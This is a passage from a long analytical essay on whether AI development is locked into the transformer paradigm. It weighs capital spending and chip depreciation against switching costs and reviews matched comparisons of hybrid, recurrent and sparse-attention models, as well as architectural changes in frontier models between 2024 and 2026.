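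### DeepMind's case for persistence

Shah and colleagues say that the current paradigm has a first-mover advantage in capital and expertise, that continued progress reduces the incentive to fund alternatives, and that no mature alternative shows similar promise.

As evidence of the head start, Shah and colleagues cite estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. As evidence of growing expertise, they note that AI courses on the education site Coursera had 6.8 million enrollments in 2023. These figures show how large the industry has become, but not how much of the investment would be useless to a competing paradigm. Shah and colleagues argue that a new paradigm could not use the existing infrastructure as efficiently. However, they define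 the current paradigm broadly enough to include any new architecture that learns from data at scale, so the head start protects large-scale learning in general much more than the transformer in particular.

They give three reasons why progress discourages investment in alternatives: unproven research is riskier, it takes longer to pay off, and a change of paradigm could strand existing assets. They also give the counterargument that an approach needing less computation becomes more valuable if frontier AI keeps needing more.

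The strength of this counterargument depends on how switching costs grow. Suppose a developer spends C a year on computation, switching costs K, and the developer wants its money back within T years. A rival design has to save a fraction of at least

K/(CT)

If K is 3 billion dollars, C is 10 billion and T is 1.5 years, the rival must save 20 per cent. If C then grows 2.4-fold to 24 billion, the required saving falls to 8.3 per cent if K stays the same, but remains 20 per cent if K also grows 2.4-fold. New code costs about the same for a model of any size, but convincing trial runs become more expensive as models grow. Higher spending therefore weakens lock-in mainly where the switching cost comes from engineering.

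The lack of a mature rival is weak evidence about the merit of the alternatives, because if the other two claims are right, even a promising alternative would be short of money and people and therefore immature. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument is not decisive, since science has gone through many paradigm shifts and nobody can know about every line of AI research.

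### How much of the investment would survive

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made capital investments of more than 210 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies expect to invest 720 to 740 billion dollars over the whole year. How strongly this spending commits them to one design depends on what they bought.

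| Investment | What a new architecture built on large matrix products could reuse | What a design that needs different chips could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Land, power and buildings | All of it | Most of it, though new chips may need different power and cooling |
| Chips | Nearly all | Very little |
| Code | Frameworks and data tools, but not all kernels or serving code | Data tools and parts of the frameworks |
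| Data and graders | Nearly all | Most, if the design still learns from data |
| Staff skill | General training experience, but not every detail of the recipe | Less, especially among kernel specialists |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure spending in that quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally depreciates over six years. The other 35 per cent went on data centres, which it depreciates over seven to 40 years. A new architecture built on matrix multiplication could use practically all of this infrastructure. A design that needed different chips could not use much of the servers and networking equipment, but could still use most of the data centre investment.

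A railway's most durable asset, its track, also fixed its gauge. Fortune (2026) cites an analysis in which steel mills and rail tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years. AI chips, by contrast, depreciate over five or six years, so they can keep owners tied to a design for only a fraction of that time unless the owners keep replacing them with similar chips.

The accounting life of a server is partly a matter of judgement. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares companies' annual reports and finds server lives of five to six years at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, and two to six at Microsoft. From the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life of some equipment from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster. On the same day, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years. Amazon had also decided to retire some equipment early, which cost about 920 million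 dollars in the last quarter of 2024, according to a filing quoted in the newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet.

The chips themselves can last longer. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) reports that Google Cloud switched off its last P100 chips nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. Neither company did so because the chips were failing. At one American research cluster, staff replaced only 0.36 per cent of A100 chips and 0.82 per cent of H100s a year, though the H100 rate is based on just 146 days of observation.

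Rapid growth makes it easier to change hardware than these lifetimes suggest. If spending on chips grew by 84 per cent every year and each chip lasted six years, the latest year's purchases would account for about 47 per cent of the original cost of all the chips in use, compared with 17 per cent if spending were constant. A fast-growing company can therefore change much of its hardware without throwing anything away. If the growth stopped, the old chips would make up most of the stock for years.

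Advance orders reduce this flexibility. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had 924 billion dollars of purchase commitments and 152 billion of leases and other obligations. These commitments total 1.08 trillion dollars and extend past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). They cover energy and leases as well as equipment, so only some of them could tie Alphabet to particular chips.

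### When a switch pays for itself

The price a company paid for a chip is a sunk cost, but the chip's present value still matters when the company considers changing AI designs. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, distinguishes a chip's historical cost from what it can still earn, what a buyer would pay for it, and what equivalent computing power would cost today. Suppose a chip bought for 40,000 dollars could either earn another 20,000 running the old design or be sold for 12,000. A developer that sold it to switch to a design that could not use it would lose 8,000, the difference between those earnings and the sale price.

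The same reasoning applies to a whole company. A hypothetical developer spends 10 billion dollars a year on computation. A rival design would do the same work for 20 per cent less, saving 2 billion a year, but switching would cost 3 billion in new code, trial runs and staff time. The switch would pay for itself in 18 months. This holds whether the developer has already spent 5 billion or 50 billion on data centres, provided the new design can use them.

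The saving is easy to overstate, however, because annual computing costs often include depreciation on chips the company already owns. Suppose depreciation makes up 6 billion of the 10 billion. Using the chips less does not recover that money, so a developer with no other use for the spare capacity saves only 20 per cent of the remaining 4 billion, or 0.8 billion a year, and the payback time rises to 45 months. If it can use the chips for other work or rent them out at a good price, the saving is again close to 2 billion.

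Recent evidence on chip rents is mixed. According to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), rents for Nvidia's older H100 chips rose by nearly 60 per cent in a year, while the company's share price fell by almost half from its October high. Some analysts think tighter credit may explain the rise. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. When chips are scarce, a design that needs fewer of them is worth more to a developer that already owns a large stock.

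The payback time also depends on delay and on the chance that the new design fails:

| Version of the invented example | Cost, in billions of dollars | Saving per year, in billions | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 3 | 2 | 18 months |
| A late release also loses 2 billion in sales | 5 | 2 | 30 months |
| The design has an even chance of working | 3 | 1 on average | 36 months |
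| Same odds, but a trial costing 0.3 billion settles the matter first | 1.65 on average | 1 on average | 20 months |
| Depreciation is 6 billion and spare chips have no use | 3 | 0.8 | 45 months |

With a trial, the developer always spends 0.3 billion but spends the other 2.7 billion only if the design works, so the average cost is 0.3 + 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.65 billion. This is a strong argument for testing alternatives before committing to them, but it assumes that a trial with a tenth of the budget reliably shows whether the design works. MiniMax's experience with hybrids suggests that this assumption may be wrong.

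### Competition and debt

Competition can delay a switch to a new design even when the switch would pay for itself. While engineers rebuild training and serving systems, they are not improving the current product, and customers may leave. But competition also rewards a developer that cuts its costs before its rivals do. It is most likely to discourage a switch when the benefits arrive late or rivals can quickly copy the design.

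The established design may also become cheaper so quickly that a rival's advantage is no longer worth pursuing. Meta told investors in October 2026 it expected to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If our invented developer achieved a tenfold improvement with its existing design, the same work would cost 1 billion dollars a year instead of 10 billion. A rival design that saved 20 per cent of that would take 15 years to repay the 3 billion. This assumes the amount of work stays the same, and if the developer responded by doing ten times as much, the payback time would return to 18 months.

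Debt matters because the costs of switching come before the savings. In the third quarter, Alphabet's capital spending was 121 per cent of its operating cash flow, and it sold 12.4 billion dollars of shares and 28.7 billion of notes, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell by 70 per cent over a year to about 62 billion dollars. Alphabet could still pay for a 3-billion-dollar switch. A smaller company that depended on borrowing would first have to persuade its lenders that an unfamiliar design was worth the risk.

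The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), released in November, warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to spread. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before. The Bank put their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion, and expected the industry to need still more financing in 2027.

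The Bank was concerned with financial stability, but the debts also give lenders an interest in which model designs developers choose. If every developer needed 20 per cent fewer chips, companies that had borrowed to buy chips and rent them out could earn less, unless lower prices attracted enough new use. A financial shock would have mixed effects on rival designs. Developers would probably postpone risky experiments, and investors would have less money for start-ups. But chip rents might fall, making experiments cheaper for anyone who still had funding.

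### What researchers work on

*Should attention be all we need?* describes two waves of unification in machine learning. Around 2015, deep learning largely displaced other methods in computer vision and language processing. Transformers then began to replace the specialised networks each field had used. This unification helps researchers read papers from other fields and borrow techniques from them.

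The paper explains the risk as a choice between exploiting a familiar method and exploring one that may fail, where each decision to exploit the familiar method makes it easier to do so again. It concludes that the only way to find out whether other approaches would work better is to put similar time and effort into them. Doing this for every candidate is infeasible, so someone has to use much weaker evidence to choose which ones to try.

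Two examples in the paper suggest that the barriers between designs are not always high. First, researchers made convolutional networks competitive on large image collections by adding some of the engineering improvements that had helped transformers in computer vision, so much of the skill acquired with one architecture was useful for another. Second, biological neurons transform incoming signals before adding them together, while artificial ones add first. Trying the biological order would often take only one changed line of code, so the difficulty of switching cannot explain why few researchers have adopted it. The paper's explanation is that they have little interest in copying biology.

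Measurements of AI research as a whole show some narrowing. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, from 2020, Joel Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of topics in AI preprints had stagnated. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research but had more influence, and company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation. The study predates most of the recent investment. It also measured topics rather than architectures, so it is better evidence of the dominance of deep learning than of the transformer.

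Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Companies built 96 per cent of the largest models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010.

Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that this concentration follows from the technology itself. Moggi treats scaling as a search heuristic, a rule of thumb about where to look for improvements. Companies that follow it look first to more computation, more data and larger models, which favours those that already have the most of each. Their advantages accumulate, and they gain influence over which improvements the field pursues next. This is a plausible account of why companies with large data centres prefer designs that use them, but Moggi does not test whether another direction of research would have been more productive.

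Concentration could also make a switch easier, because a company with billions of users and its own chips, such as Google, can spread the cost of a new design over far more computation than a university or a start-up can.

### Money for other approaches

Investors have put large sums into a few companies that want to move away from today's language models. AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, raised about $1 billion in 2026 to develop systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Ineffable Intelligence raised a similar amount. Its founder, David Silver, led work on DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo and wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience instead of from human text.

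In the third quarter, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested an average of 1 billion dollars about every ten and a half hours. Comparing this with the start-ups' funding exaggerates the gap in research money, because much of the four companies' spending serves existing customers. The cost of a frontier training run is a better guide to what the start-ups can do. Each run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so 1 billion would pay for a few full-scale attempts, but not for the years of repeated experiments behind the transformer's recipe.

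Both companies also remain within DeepMind's broad definition of the current paradigm, since they rely on learning and expect to benefit from more computation. Their funding shows that investors will fund alternatives to predicting human text, at least when a famous researcher is in charge, but it is much weaker evidence that they would fund systems that don't depend on large-scale learning. Unconventional AI, the company behind the oscillator models, departs further from existing hardware. It raised $475 million in its first round in 2025, also under a well-known founder.

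All of this is compatible with DeepMind's forecast that the current paradigm will keep attracting the vast majority of research investment. Total funding is growing so fast that alternatives can receive a smaller share each year and still have more to spend. If AI funding grew tenfold while their share fell by half, they would receive five times as much as before. A new design needs enough money for a convincing trial, which even a tiny share of the total can provide.

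## Whether transformers are better or only better supported

Since 2024, several groups have funded serious trials of alternatives to the transformer. The results matter because lock-in does harm only if developers are passing over something better. The most useful trials use the same data and about the same amount of computation for both designs. This removes the advantage of a larger budget, but the transformer still benefits from engineers' experience in training it.

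### Comparisons with equal data and computation

Nvidia ran an early trial of this kind in 2024, training models with 8 billion weights on up to 3.5 trillion tokens of text. Pure Mamba models matched the transformer on many tests but did worse when they had to copy from the prompt. A hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a closer comparison, made at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The researchers started from the institute's Olmo 3, a transformer with 6.8 billion weights, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet. This is a recurrent layer that partly erases an old entry in its summary before writing a new one. The hybrid had 7.0 billion weights and trained at about the same speed. Over a run of about 6 trillion tokens, it matched Olmo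 3's error on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, and Olmo 3's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU with 49 per cent fewer.

| Test, after further training | Olmo 3 | Olmo Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| A harder version of MMLU | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| A coding test not used in developing Olmo 3 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
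| Finding details in 4,000 tokens | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| Finding details in 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

In the last two rows, both models were extended to long texts with the same method. The hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens with a different method, but that method was not applied to Olmo 3, so about 6 points of the 14-point gap can be attributed to the architecture. The layers that the hybrid replaced used sliding windows of 4,096 tokens, so the result doesn't show that the hybrid would beat a model with full attention in every layer.

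To see whether the advantage would last at larger sizes, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller models of up to 1 billion weights and fitted the scaling law

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many tokens to reach the same error. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for B do not overlap, but they come close: at their nearest ends, 87.1 and 88.7, the transformer would need only 9 per cent more tokens. For a training run of 10^22 operations, the fitted curves put the hybrid's error 0.042 lower, with an interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher. The hybrid is probably more efficient, but these runs leave the size of the gain very uncertain.

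Other small comparisons range from a tie to a modest lead for hybrids. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that several hybrids had almost the same error curves as full attention at 480 million weights. In *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1*, Liu, He and Qiu (2026) trained models of 376 million to 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens. Their hybrids had lower errors than a standard full-attention model, but so did a model that kept full attention in every layer and only dropped the usual information about word position from some of them. A transformer may therefore be able to gain part of a hybrid's lead through a much smaller change.

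### When standard tests hide a weakness

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, compared transformers with purely recurrent models in 64 training runs at Meta. The models had 1.3 to 8 billion weights and were trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. Allen-Zhu trained each design at its two or three best step sizes, so that a badly chosen one would not decide the result.

With a small addition called Canon layers, the simplest recurrent design had a higher average score on 13 standard tests than the transformers at every size. Allen-Zhu then gave the models a few statements about people's birth years, scattered among 500 unrelated tokens, and asked for one of the years. Every recurrent model did worse than the transformers of its size, although the recurrent models at the two smaller sizes had trained on longer texts, which should have helped them. The standard tests did not reveal this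 weakness because they largely measure knowledge stored in the weights, and the birth years were only in the prompt.

Canon layers also improved the transformer. A Canon layer computes a weighted sum of a token's numbers and those of the three tokens before it, then adds the result to the token's numbers. These layers increase the number of weights by less than 0.2 per cent. At 8 billion weights, a transformer with Canon layers reached the ordinary transformer's best MMLU score with about 30 per cent fewer tokens. That is close to the saving in the Olmo comparison, and Gated DeltaNet normally includes a similar mixing of neighbouring tokens, so some of Olmo Hybrid's advantage may come from this mixing rather than from recurrence.

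These trials offer little evidence that full attention in every layer is the best design, but more evidence that a good language model needs attention in at least some layers.

### What the move to transformers gained

It seems clearer that the transformer originally replaced recurrent networks because it was better. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading recurrent network for language before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reduce the removable error to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5.

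The gain depends on scale because the two designs have different exponents in their scaling laws. Suppose the LSTM's removable error falls as C^(−0.07) and the transformer's as C^(−0.10). The transformer can then match an LSTM trained with computation C by using an amount proportional to C^(0.07/0.10), or C^0.7. Its advantage, the ratio of the two amounts, grows as C^0.3 and so doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. These exponents are only illustrative, but Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Most other improvements they tested, such as better normalisation, saved about the same proportion of computation at every scale.

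Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimate that the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the required computation 352-fold. All the improvements they could account for between 2012 and 2023 cut it 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the change of architecture makes up 72 per cent of that total (ln 352/ln 3,360). Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* instead credits progress mainly to many small changes. Both accounts could be partly right, since an older estimate puts the total gain at 22,000-fold, and small changes could explain the remaining factor of 6.5.

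These figures count operations rather than hours. LSTMs run slowly on GPUs because they process tokens one after another, but that cannot explain a gap in the number of operations. This is good evidence that the transformer did not win only through the hardware lottery. The size of the gain is much less certain, because the largest model tested had 29 million weights, and Olmo Hybrid has about 240 times as many. Gundlach and colleagues also found very little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The comparison excludes later recurrent designs, so it cannot show that transformers are better than those.

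### Why hybrids keep some attention

A fixed-size summary cannot hold an unlimited amount of detail. There are 2^m possible lists of m bits, but a summary of s bits can take only 2^s values. If s is smaller than m, at least two different lists must produce the same summary, and a model that repeats the list from that summary will get at least one of them wrong. Full attention avoids this because its storage grows with the text. At 32,000 tokens, an attention layer of Olmo 3's size stores 128 mebibytes even in a memory-saving form. A Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 mebibyte at any length.

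Recall can fail well before the summary runs out of bits, because stored entries interfere with one another. The summary in Olmo Hybrid's layer has about 550,000 numbers, or 8.8 million bits at 16 bits each, while 500 tokens carry fewer than 10,000 bits. In its simplest form, a recurrent layer stores each value under a key, which is a list of numbers. A lookup returns the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by how closely its key matches the requested one.

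Suppose it stores 5 under (1, 0) and 9 under (0, 1). Asking for (1, 0) returns 5×1 + 9×0 = 5, which is correct. If it also stores 4 under (0.6, 0.8), the same request returns 5 + 4×0.6 = 7.4. The first two keys don't interfere because they are at right angles, but no third two-number key can be at right angles to both. Olmo Hybrid's keys have 96 numbers, so each of its 30 heads can store at most 96 entries without interference. Gated DeltaNet reduces the errors by correcting old entries as it writes, but this doesn't raise the limit. The model also has to learn to choose which details to store before it sees the question. Allen-Zhu found that recurrent models learned to recall details from the prompt far more slowly than transformers.

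Recurrent layers are better at following a long series of changes, such as repeated swaps of cups with a ball under one of them. In Olmo Hybrid's version of Gated DeltaNet, one update can turn the stored pair (3, 7) into (7, 3). The more common version can only move the two numbers towards their average, (5, 5), where their original order is lost. According to Merrill and colleagues, the Qwen and Kimi hybrids use the common version, so their success cannot come from this ability.

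Merrill and colleagues tested a task that needs both skills. A program swaps several pointers many times, and the model must then follow one pointer to a position in a long list and report the bit there. Small transformers and purely recurrent models got worse as the programs grew, while a hybrid stayed almost perfect. But when the hybrid used the common version of Gated DeltaNet, its accuracy fell to 57 per cent at 128 swaps, where guessing would give 50. Merrill and colleagues also proved that hybrids can do this task at any length and that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot, though the result for transformers assumes an unproven conjecture. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves limits on transformers in a related setting without such an assumption.

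In trained hybrids, the two kinds of layer also seem to share the work of recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers help determine what to look for and the attention layers then retrieve it.

### A limit on sparse attention

*Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (Ding, 2026) proved in November that sparse attention makes one task much harder for a model with few layers.

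The input is a table of N random bits followed by several blocks of random bits. Each block gives one binary digit of an address, which is 1 if the block contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. The answer is the table entry at that address. For a table of 16 entries, the blocks 1000, 1100, 0111 and 1011 give the digits 1, 0, 1 and 1. The binary number 1011 is 11 in decimal, so the answer is entry 11, counting from zero.

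Full attention can do this in two layers. In the first, attention collects the number of ones in every block at the last token, and the feed-forward part computes the address. In the second, attention retrieves the entry at that address.

In a sparse model, each token reads only k others per layer. A model with L layers needs the last one for the lookup, which leaves L − 1 to find the address. In those layers, a token can combine information from only about k^(L−1) others. If this is far less than N, the token will miss bits in almost every block, and missing even one bit leaves a 50% chance of getting the digit right. If each token can hold only a little information, the model also cannot carry the whole table to the last layer. Ding proves that choosing the k tokens by their content does not get around this. Under these limits, the model does barely better than guessing, even if L layers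 are enough for every token to influence the last token.

The difficulty disappears with a little more depth. Ding also shows that sparse attention can solve the task exactly whenever k^(L−1) is at least N. With k at 2,048, as in MiniMax's M3, three layers can handle 2,048², or about 4.2 million, entries. M3 accepts a million tokens and has 57 sparse layers. The theorem shows that sparse attention can require extra depth, not that current models are unable to do the task. A problem made of many such steps might need many layers, but the proof doesn't address that case.

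Ding suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have fallen further behind closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Ding estimates that sparse-attention models lagged by about six months by late 2026. Most large open-weight developers adopted sparse attention during this period.

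That is only a correlation. Ding accepts that differences in computation, reinforcement learning data and later training also matter, but does not measure them. Three of the six developers on Ding's list adopted sparse attention only in August 2026 or later, after the slowdown began. The makers of the leading closed models do not publish their attention designs, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models use sparse attention. A convincing test would be to train the same large model with and without it. When MiniMax did this at 109 billion weights, the prediction errors were nearly identical.

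### The collapse of an argument against faster attention

Developers would not have to trade quality for speed if an algorithm could produce full attention's exact output with far fewer operations. Theorists argued that, for long texts of n tokens, no algorithm could reduce the number of operations from n² to a lower power of n, such as n^1.9. Their argument rested on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the satisfiability problem.

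That problem is to find true-or-false settings for N variables that meet a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2^N steps. The hypothesis held that no method could reduce the exponent by the same fixed proportion, say to 0.95N, for every number of variables per condition.

Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, sets out the usual first step in connecting this problem to others:

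1. Divide the variables into two halves, and list all 2^(N/2) settings of each half.
2. For each setting, write a row of digits with a 1 for every condition that it does not meet by itself.
3. Look for a row from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same place. Together, those two settings meet every condition.

The obvious way to do the third step is to compare every row in one list with every row in the other, much as attention compares every token with every earlier one. Theorists showed how to turn this search into an attention calculation. An algorithm that computed attention in n^1.9 steps could then solve satisfiability in about (2^(N/2))^1.9 = 2^(0.95N) steps, contradicting the hypothesis.

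In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the exponent in the new running time grows more slowly than N. Solving satisfiability in 2^(0.95N) steps is therefore possible. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker conjecture from 1990, but it rules out only algorithms much faster than 2^(0.95N), so a fast attention algorithm would not contradict it.

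Some proofs about attention assume that the row search itself is slow. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) still uses this assumption. The refuted hypothesis no longer supports it, but it could still be true, since a fast method for satisfiability need not give a fast way to search arbitrary rows. Zhou shows that a new conjecture from Wen Fang and colleagues would imply that the search is slow, but applies this result to comparing sequences, not to attention.

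The refutation does not provide a faster way to compute attention. The old argument showed that a fast algorithm for attention would give a fast one for satisfiability, but a fast algorithm for satisfiability need not give one for attention. Huang and Chen give a faster attention algorithm, but its benefit depends on how many numbers attention uses to compare two tokens. With two or three numbers, the work grows almost in proportion to the text's length. With d numbers, it grows roughly as the length raised to the power 2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1), where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. Olmo 3 uses 128 numbers, which gives an exponent of 1.97. For a million tokens, that would reduce the work by a factor of about 1.5, but overheads could easily cancel the gain.

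### Rivals that nobody has tuned

The new designs in these trials all closely resemble the transformer. They learn by gradient descent, consist mostly of matrix products, keep the transformer's feed-forward layers, and can use most of its training recipe. No matched test covers designs that lack these advantages and have never had comparable tuning.

Tuning can matter more than the differences researchers are trying to measure. Allen-Zhu's ordinary 8-billion-weight transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one that Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget. Adding Canon layers to a transformer raised the average score by only 0.8 to 1.5 points. A new design with a real advantage that small could easily lose to the transformer because of poor settings. Gundlach and colleagues note that researchers long thought a simple form of gradient descent was much worse than Adam, the usual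 method for training transformers. Later work found very little difference once the settings were right.

This is a reason to take Olmo Hybrid's results seriously, since the hybrid did well with settings taken largely from a transformer. But it does not justify assuming that untested designs are good. Most new ideas in machine learning probably fail on their merits, though researchers cannot identify which ones from poorly tuned trials.

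Cheap tests on artificial tasks could help researchers choose what to tune. Allen-Zhu ran such tests on models with under 100 million weights, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run, and the results predicted most of the differences between designs that later appeared at 8 billion weights. However, those designs were all variants of attention and recurrence, and the tasks may be less informative about more unusual ones.

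A fair trial at moderate size is also affordable. Allen-Zhu's largest runs cost about $100,000 each, so three runs for each of ten neglected designs would cost about $3 million, around 1 per cent of the cost of a $300 million frontier training run. This estimate excludes the engineering needed to make each design fast enough to train, which could cost more than the runs for the most unusual designs.

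## What changed in frontier models between 2024 and 2026

Developers changed their models substantially without waiting for perfectly fair trials. In the summer of 2024, most leading language models answered immediately, and most of those with open weights used full attention in every layer. By September 2026, leading models routinely reasoned at length before answering, and only one of the eleven leading open-weight models listed in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* still used full attention in every layer. These changes show which parts of the paradigm developers could replace within about two years.

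### Reasoning before answering

In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. Earlier models could reason step by step when asked, but developers had taught them mostly with example answers and human ratings. On the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, OpenAI reported average scores of 74 per cent for o1 and 12 per cent for its older GPT-4o. Scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason, so developers had two more ways to improve models by using more computation.

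DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published its weights and training method. In an experiment called R1-Zero, the company skipped the example answers and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model's score on the same competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Google and Anthropic had also released reasoning models by the end of February, so several leading developers had adopted the approach within six months.

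DeepSeek's method compares a model's answers to the same question. The model answers the question several times, a grader scores each answer, and the training program subtracts the group's average from each score. If one answer in four is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answer more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.25. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on a later model, puts the budget for training after pretraining at more than 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining.

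Reinforcement learning changed none of the four levels, since it adjusts the same weights in the same layers, but it created much of the demand for changing the architecture. The resulting long chains of reasoning made full attention use more memory and computation, because a model has to store and reread data about every token it writes. DeepSeek described ordinary attention as an obstacle both to running models on long texts and to training them further. Nvidia gave reasoning workloads as a main reason for its hybrid design.

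### Mixture-of-experts layers

In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. This lets developers add weights without adding much computation per token.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts in nearly every layer. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that the router picks 16 of them for each token, and that two more experts process every token. The model has 2.78 trillion weights but uses 104 billion, or 3.7 per cent, for each token. Its predecessor, K2, used 8 of 384 experts for each token.

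Google researchers had applied the idea to large language models by 2017, but it became standard much later. Ten of the eleven leading open-weight models of September 2026 use it.

Nvidia tested a refinement in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). It shortened the list of numbers representing each token from 4,096 to 1,024 before the experts processed it. This made room for more experts, so each token used 22 of 512 instead of 6 of 128. Both versions had about 73 billion weights, used about 8 billion per token, and trained on a trillion tokens with the same settings. The refined version scored 52.9 on a harder form of MMLU, compared with 48.3 for the other, and also did better in the other four areas tested.

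Mixture-of-experts models complicate reinforcement learning. One program generates answers and another adjusts the weights, and small differences between them can send the same token to different experts. DeepSeek found that recording which experts produced each answer, and using the same ones when adjusting the weights, was crucial for stable training.

Experts also run better on some hardware than on others. On average, each of K3's 896 experts receives one token in 56. With 16-bit weights, a B200 chip needs about 310 tokens per expert to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, so the system would have to process about 17,000 tokens at once. K3's 4-bit weights lower that number, but Kimi (2026) still recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips. Experts are still learned networks made of matrix products, and they do not change any of the four levels.

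### Sparse attention, from DeepSeek to Kimi

DeepSeek brought sparse attention into a leading open-weight model in September 2025, with an experimental version of V3.2. Its design works in three steps:

1. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a cheap relevance score.
2. The model keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores.
3. Attention runs as usual, but only over those tokens.

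The score of an earlier token s is

I = w_1·max(0, q_1·k_s) + w_2·max(0, q_2·k_s) + …

with one term for each head of the indexer. The current token supplies the lists q and the weights w, and the earlier token supplies the list k_s. Suppose there are two heads, with q_1 = (1, 2), q_2 = (2, −1), w_1 = 0.5 and w_2 = 1. An earlier token with k = (3, 1) scores 0.5×5 + 1×5 = 7.5. One with k = (−1, 2) scores 0.5×3 + 0 = 1.5, because the second product is negative and counts as zero. One with k = (1, −1) scores 0 + 3 = 3. If the model could keep only two tokens, it would drop the second.

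At the end of a 131,072-token text, attention then processes 1/64 as many tokens as before. The indexer still scores every token against every earlier one, but this takes much less computation than full attention.

DeepSeek added sparse attention to a finished model instead of training a new one. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate full attention. Then it turned on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens, about 6 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain V3.

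Neither DeepSeek's own tests nor outside tests showed a substantial loss of quality. On a long-document reasoning test by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, the sparse version scored four points higher than the model it came from. The extra training could explain the gain, but a serious loss would probably have shown up.

The other large open-weight developers followed over the next 13 months or so. The dates below come from Ding, except Mistral's and Kimi's second, which come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs.

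| Developer | First model with learned sparse attention | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3.2-Exp | September 2025 |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | February 2026 |
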